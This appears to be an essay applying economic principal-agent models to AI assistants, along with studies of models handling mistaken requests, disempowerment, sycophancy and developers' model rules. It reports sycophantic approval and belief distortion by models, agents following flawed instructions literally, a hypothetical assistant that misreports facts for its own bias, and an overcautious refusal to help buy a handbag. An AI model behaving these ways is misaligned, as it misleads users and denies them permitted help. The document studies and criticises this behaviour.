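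The games also last one round, the principal is rational, and giving feedback takes her no time or effort. Garber and colleagues leave open whether examples like theirs are common in real life. In the file game, the obvious remedy is for the assistant to say "modern" if it can. The game is more relevant when the assistant knows far more than it can explain, or when the principal has no time to read the explanation. Messages then have to be short, and their proof that the assistant can always wait applies only when communication is unlimited.

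### When their aims differ

So far, the assistant has wanted exactly what the principal wants. Economists have long studied advisers who want something slightly different. Suppose a principal needs to buy between 0 and 1 terabyte of storage. The right amount, s, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the assistant knows it. The principal wants to buy s, but the assistant wants her to buy s + b, perhaps because its training rewarded sales. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the amount bought and the amount they want.

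If b is 0.1 and she believed whatever number the assistant reported, it would report a number 0.1 too high. She knows this, so she can't take an exact figure at face value. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that, in equilibrium, such an adviser reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk because sending it takes no resources and commits nobody.

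With b = 0.1, the most the assistant can credibly convey is "low" for s below 0.3 and "high" for s above it. She buys 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". An assistant that sees exactly 0.3 wants her to buy 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both purchases, so it has no reason to prefer either word. An interval of length L adds L³/12 to her average loss:

Deciding on its advice: (0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031

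Delegating: 0.1² = 0.01

She loses about a third as much by letting the assistant buy what it likes. Its choice is always slightly too large, but it uses everything the assistant knows.

With b = 0.3, the assistant can't give credible advice, so she buys 0.5 whatever it says and loses 1/12, about 0.083. Delegating would raise her loss to 0.3² = 0.09, so she should keep the decision.

| Bias b | Intervals the advice can distinguish | Loss if she decides | Loss if she delegates |
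|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.09 |

The principal does better by delegating when the agent's bias is below about 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that, in general, a principal prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent unless their conflict is too large relative to her own uncertainty. For example, if she already knew that she needed between 0 and 0.3 terabytes, she could buy 0.15 and lose only 0.0075 on average. Delegating to an agent with a bias of 0.1 would then be worse than deciding herself.

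Dessein also found that a principal who delegates usually does worse if she keeps a veto, unless the conflict between her interests and the agent's is extreme. An off switch is a veto. In the original off-switch game, a rational principal's veto never does harm, but that principal knows U, whereas Dessein's knows less than her agent. An agent that expects an ill-informed veto may have to propose something the principal will accept, even if another option would suit her better.

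The right to decide matters less when the only options are yes and no. *Accept or Reject* finds that in such decisions, informative advice to an uninformed principal leads to the same outcome as delegation. Suppose an action's value to the principal is s, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and its value to the assistant is s + 0.1. The assistant recommends the action whenever s is above −0.1. The principal follows this advice because the action's expected value to her is 0.45 when the assistant recommends it and −0.55 when it doesn't. The outcome is therefore the same as if the assistant had decided.

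### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A principal with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate's choice. But if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, she approves his proposals without checking them, which gives him the real authority.

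In their model, a principal and an agent look for a project. The principal has probability q of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how well their interests agree. The principal picks her favourite if she is informed, and otherwise accepts whatever an informed agent proposes.

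her payoff = qB + (1 − q)eαB − cost of her own effort

If B = 10, α = 0.8, q = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the principal gets 3 + 2.8 = 5.8 before her effort costs. She chooses the project herself 30% of the time and approves the agent's proposal 35% of the time. In the remaining 35%, neither has learned anything, so no project goes ahead. Although she has all the formal authority, the agent effectively makes more than half of the decisions that lead to a project.

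If she gave him formal authority and nothing else changed, he would pick his favourite whenever he was informed, and her payoff would drop to 5.5. But Aghion and Tirole argue that he would also work harder, because she could no longer overrule him. If e rose to 0.7 as a result, her payoff would rise to 6.5.

Real authority also shifts to the agent when the principal has too much to supervise, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors share the right to intervene. For example, someone who has to approve 200 of an AI assistant's actions in an afternoon can refuse any of them, but she will have time to understand only a few. She has little control over the rest, even if the assistant never acts without her approval.

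### Where the analogy breaks

An employee may stop looking for projects if his boss keeps overruling him. A fully loyal assistant has no preferred projects of its own, so its principal needn't give up authority to keep it motivated. With α = 1 in the example above and no change in effort, the principal gets 6.5 whether or not she delegates.

The economists' agent also knows what the principal wants but prefers something else. An assistant may instead be loyal but have misread her goal. Suppose it would buy 0.1 terabytes too much only because it thinks she takes more photographs than she does. It has no motive to misreport the facts, so it can tell her exactly what it knows about storage. She then loses nothing by deciding for herself, compared with 0.01 by delegating. She should now keep the decision, even though the gap between what she wants and what the assistant would choose is the same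 size as before.

Honesty changes the result even when the assistant is biased. Cheap-talk models assume that an adviser will distort the truth whenever this helps it. If developers could train an assistant to report facts accurately regardless of what it wants the principal to do, she could use all its information and still make the decision herself. If the assistant instead distorts its reports and she believes them, she buys 0.1 too much every time, just as if she had delegated the decision.

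The most important difference may be that both sides in these models know the bias, b. A manager has some idea of what her employees want from their careers. Pradhan et al. and Betley et al. found biases in language models that varied with the model and the subject, and most users would have had no way to detect them. If the principal believes the bias is 0.1 but there is a 10% chance that it is 1, she loses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 on average by delegating, which is more than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring the assistant. A small chance of a large conflict can therefore outweigh the usual advantage of delegating. In that case, Dessein's result also no longer counts against keeping a veto.

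## What language-model assistants do with mistaken requests

A programmer runs a script, gets an error because Python can't find a module, and asks her coding agent to reinstall the missing package. The package is already on her machine, but her script is running in a different Python environment with its own set of packages, so repeating the installation will produce the same error. An agent that checked which environment the script was using could switch to the right one and solve the problem.

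*BASIS*, which tests what language models do when a request is based on a false belief, opens with this example. The programmer is in much the same position as the principal who orders the diverted train.

### Building and scoring the test

Ruan and colleagues drew 100 cases about software, 120 about personal preferences, 70 about culture and 100 about education from four existing datasets. Each dataset supplied the real situation and a sketch of the user's background. A language model then made up what the user had seen, what she wrongly concluded from it and what she asked for, along with a ten-turn history of her attempts to deal with the problem. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored the results for plausibility and consistency. The researchers regenerated any case that scored below 4 out of 5, and dropped a case after five failed attempts.

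In one of the culture cases, a home cook tries to dissolve Chinese sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock concentrate. The model InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together, which answers the question but doesn't help with the meal. GPT-5 helped by explaining that the paste doesn't work that way and describing a better way to prepare it.

The researchers compared two ways of prompting. In the separate version, one prompt asks the model what the user believes, another asks about her background, and a third just asks it to help her. The model answers each without seeing its other answers. In the guided version, a single prompt tells the model to infer her belief and background and use both in its solution. In both versions, the model sees what she saw and what she asked for, but not the real situation. The table gives the solution's average score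 out of 100 across the four subjects.

| Model | Asked only to help | Told to infer her belief and background | The same, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

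The guided prompt helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B most, by about 13 and 12 points. A prompt that told the same two models to reason step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs, left them at 26.0 and 20.7, so longer thinking doesn't explain the gain. These models can apparently work out more about a user's mistake than they use when she simply asks for help.

Giving the models more of the user's history made a bigger difference. Ten turns added about 31 points for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Training also helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, which was rewarded for getting the belief, the background and the solution right. Its average solution score with ten turns of history rose from 31.6 to 41.1. Before training, it told a developer with a database connection problem to tidy up his certificate paths, as he had suggested. Afterwards, it found that the software wasn't passing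 on his security settings.

The low scores in the first column probably make the models look worse than they are. Nobody can be sure from one error message that a package is installed in another environment. A working agent would run a command to find out, but this test requires an immediate solution. The scoring may also favour the guided prompt. A language model marks each answer against a checklist, and the instructions for writing the checklists require an answer to refute the user's misconception explicitly. A model that has just described the misconception is more likely to do that, even if its practical advice is no better.

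Language models wrote the cases and the checklists, and the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, is also one of the models in the table. People who checked 300 of its judgements agreed with 83–87% of them, so the scores are probably a fairly accurate measure of how well the responses meet the checklists. It is less clear whether the invented users resemble real ones, who may hold several false beliefs at once or be vague about what they think.

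### Real coding sessions

Ruan and colleagues also studied real requests from SWE-Chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents. They set aside repetitive conversations, drew 100 at random from those with more than eight turns, and had software experts judge the programmer's instruction in each. The experts judged 53 instructions complete and correct, 24 incomplete, 14 incorrect, and 9 both incomplete and incorrect.

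The 47% figure includes incomplete instructions as well as mistaken ones. About half of the 47 were only incomplete, and 23 of the 100 instructions contained an actual error. Following the instruction literally wouldn't have been enough in any of the 47 cases. In 19 it couldn't have met the real requirements at all, and in 28 it would have met them only partly. The experts attributed 25 of the gaps to the programmer's limited view of the project, and 17 to her preferences, experience or assumptions.

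| What the agent did | Sessions | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction literally | 22 | 46.8% |
| Asked a question, but accepted the mistaken framing | 16 | 34.0% |
| Recognised the gap and acted on it | 9 | 19.1% |

The middle row shows why it isn't enough to count how often an agent asks questions. The principal can answer some questions without either side discovering the mistake. "Which version of the package should I reinstall?" is one such question, as is "Do you still want the 9:00?"

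With only 47 cases, the true share of agents that recognise and fix the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%. Long sessions may be long because they started badly, in which case the 47% figure is too high for coding requests in general. The experts could also read the whole conversation before judging, whereas the agent had to act before the conversation was over. Still, the programmers and their projects were real, and the agent didn't find the problem in 38 of the 47 cases.

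### When a false belief is worth correcting

Every user in *BASIS* is mistaken, so a model could do well by suspecting a mistake in every request, but people would soon tire of such an assistant. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also counts needless help as a failure. It tests a robot in a simulated home, where the robot watches people do their tasks and must decide at each step whether to act or stay out of the way.

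In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing while his mistake makes no difference to him. Once he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot should fetch it from the refrigerator and hand it to him. To do this, a robot has to keep a record of what each person believes, separate from its record of where things are.

Zhang and colleagues built a system, MindClaw, that keeps both records and chooses at each step whether to update them, reason about someone's beliefs, act or wait. It scored 36.6% for intervening at the right moment and 14.4% for getting the task right. Vision-language models without this structure scored below about 12% and 4% on the same measures. All of these scores are low, so knowing when to help seems hard even in a simple simulated home.

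The rule makes sense in terms of the value of information, since a fact that changes no decision isn't worth an interruption. But an assistant that waits until a false belief blocks the task can speak up too late. David loses only a minute in front of an empty cupboard. The principal's false belief about the 9:00, however, won't get in her way until she is on the train, and by then the coach will have left. The assistant would do better to speak up when a false belief is about to affect a choice that is hard to undo.

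Another test treats silence in nearly the opposite way. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that the researchers think help people stay in control of their lives. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of user messages and the researchers kept 500. OpenAI's o3 then marked each reply out of ten, taking off points for each fault.

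In the misinformation test, the user sends a long paragraph that contains one false statement and makes no request. The models averaged 39.6%. They typically didn't repeat the false statement, but they didn't point it out either. Since the user hasn't said what the paragraph is for, the model can't tell whether the error matters. But a correction in a chat takes one sentence and is easier to ignore than a robot interrupting someone in the kitchen, so there is a good case for a lower threshold for pointing out errors in writing.

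### Handing over the judgement

The users discussed so far knew what they wanted but were wrong about the facts. Some people ask an assistant to tell them what to think of a partner, whether they behaved badly, or what to do next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such exchanges in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic.

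On one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Deferring to an assistant or losing a skill doesn't count by itself. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS still gets where she wants to go.

A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment in the rest, from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings in a check. To protect people's privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than the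 conversations themselves.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software.

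The assistant confirmed what users already suspected, for example that their relatives were plotting against them, more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. In other conversations it called someone's partner toxic, or wrote messages that the user sent word for word. Some of these users later told the assistant they regretted it, and one of the study's summaries includes the phrase "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted in ways that didn't fit their values appeared in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message don't tell the chatbot.

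The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. But ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, that they had acted against their values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. Users can't mark an assistant down for a false belief they still hold.

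These comparisons don't show that the risky replies caused the good ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to defer.

### Decisions and unusual values

*HumanAgencyBench* tests more directly how models respond when users hand over decisions. In one set of messages, the user asks the model to make an important choice for her, such as whether to quit her job, and says she will act on the answer. She also gives reasons for the model to decide, such as stress. A model gets full marks if it leaves the decision to her.

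Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. The typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. Sturgeon and colleagues treat this as a fault because they assume that people shouldn't rely on current models for such a decision after one brief exchange. That is reasonable when the model has read only one paragraph about someone's life. But a recommendation with reasons can also help a person decide well, and a model that leaves the decision to her without giving useful information has done little for her. The principal with the noon meeting would rather hear "the train is diverted, so I'd take the coach" than be told the choice is hers.

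In another set, the user has an odd but harmless value, such as a strong liking for palindromes, and must choose between it and something more conventional, like money. The model should accept the value and help her act on it. Meta's models did best, at 56.2%, and Anthropic's worst, at 25.1%.

Together with the misinformation test, these results suggest that models don't reliably distinguish mistakes about means from disagreements about ends. An assistant should correct a false statement but not an unusual value, yet average scores on the two tests were similar, at 39.6% for correcting false statements and 42.1% for leaving values alone. Anthropic's models were the most willing to hand a big decision back to the user and also the most inclined to argue with her values.

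The newest models in the study were from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, and each test was a single model-written message. The marking is also partly subjective. When 468 people marked 900 of the replies, o3 agreed moderately well with their average, and better than the people did with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues ask readers not to treat the scores as a ranking.

### Deferring too much

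The Decoder describes another request that rests on a false belief. A person asked whether it was all right to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that parks deliberately don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o accepted the false belief, praising the person's intention to clean up and blaming the park.

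The exchange comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them too much. Earlier research mostly measured it by whether a model accepts a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues instead measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do.

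On general requests for advice, the models approved 48% more often than people did. The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. They also approved of 47% of a set of harmful actions that included lying and forging a signature.

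Approval given this easily is weak evidence that the user was right. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that she was in the right, and that the model approves 90% of the time when she was (an invented figure) and 51% of the time when she wasn't. After it approves, she should raise her estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.51), or about 64%. If a frank friend would also approve 90% of the time when she was right but only 10% of the time when she was wrong, the friend's approval should raise it to 90%.

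People don't seem to discount the model's approval much. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system over eight turns. One version of the system endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and rated their willingness to apologise or make amends about half a point lower.

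Two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, found larger effects in the same directions. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence. The agreeable replies may have had these effects partly because they were less likely to mention how things looked to the other person, which is often what the user most needs to know about her situation.

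Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable replies 9–15% better and were 13% more inclined to use the system again. This agrees with the thumbs-up figures for Claude, but unlike the Claude data, the experiments can show cause and effect because they assigned people to a version at random. They had no neutral version for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. All the participants were in the United States, and the 11 models included some as old as GPT-4o, so current rates may differ.

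### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic published its counterpart, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to look past the wording of a request. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. A new part of the Spec covers how earlier conversations, memories and other context should shape a model's idea of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude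 should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and consider the goal behind them. If a user asks it to fix one bug, for instance, it should point out others it notices, but needn't fix them.

By either standard, an agent shouldn't just reinstall the package. The coding agents that followed 22 flawed instructions to the letter fell short of both standards, as did the models in *BASIS* that solved more problems once a prompt told them to think about the user's beliefs. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and is looking for training methods that would help.

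A model that goes beyond the literal words of a request to infer intent can end up disregarding what the person meant. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thought an earlier version of the Spec needed models to follow the spirit of a request in order to work well, but worried about where this would lead as they became more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. The main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. One such case would be a user who repeats a strange order after hearing the facts.

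OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree on what a model should do after spotting a mistake. Under the OpenAI (2025) version of the Spec, models should give users the information they need to make informed decisions, and follow their requests except in certain harmful categories. The newer version adds that models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should say when a plan seems mistaken and then respect the user's decision about matters within her own life and purview. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then fix it her way. Where a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards her autonomy, which is close to soft paternalism.

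Models break these rules by leaving out the warning, as when they took the poster's side in half of the Reddit conflicts, and by not respecting a choice that is the user's to make, as when they argued with someone about her fondness for palindromes. The models that argued this way in *HumanAgencyBench* were older than Anthropic's constitution.

*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, March 2026), a small study, tested three models on three scripted conversations with a distressed user. In one, she says that people treat her as past her prime at thirty, then asks which luxury item would make her look impressive. In the others, she asks where to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, mentioning appetite suppressants and surgery. All three models nearly always told her that what she asked for wouldn't solve the underlying problem. GPT-5.4 then supported the request in 91% of sessions and Grok 4.1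 in 99%. Claude 4.6 never did, and in the luxury script it gave her no shopping information.

Lee regards helping after such a warning as a kind of capitulation. But GPT-5.4's reply about the luxury item looks close to right under the companies' own rules. It told the user that a bag wasn't why people didn't take her seriously, then suggested choosing one to suit herself rather than other people. Claude's refusal is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's constitution, because buying a handbag is legal, harms nobody and is clearly the user's own decision. The weight-loss script is a more difficult case, because the request involves drugs and surgery and the user began by saying that she had felt like she was dying. Lee ran 900 sessions, but they repeat three scripts with the models' randomness turned down, so they amount to little more than nine different conversations.

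Under both documents, models should also consider a person's wellbeing. The new Spec covers this under "care", which Newsroom America describes as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on. Anthropic's constitution is more explicit about time and says Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should also consider whether she would, on reflection, endorse relying on it.

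A quick rating can't measure that, and ratings have long been an important part of training. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over a user's judgement and drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Picking the replies that the preference model scored highest left the share of disempowering ones roughly unchanged. The preference model didn't reward replies that took over people's judgement, as raw thumbs-up ratings might have, but it didn't reliably penalise them either. If Claude is to follow the constitution on this point, it has to learn to do so from some other part of its training.
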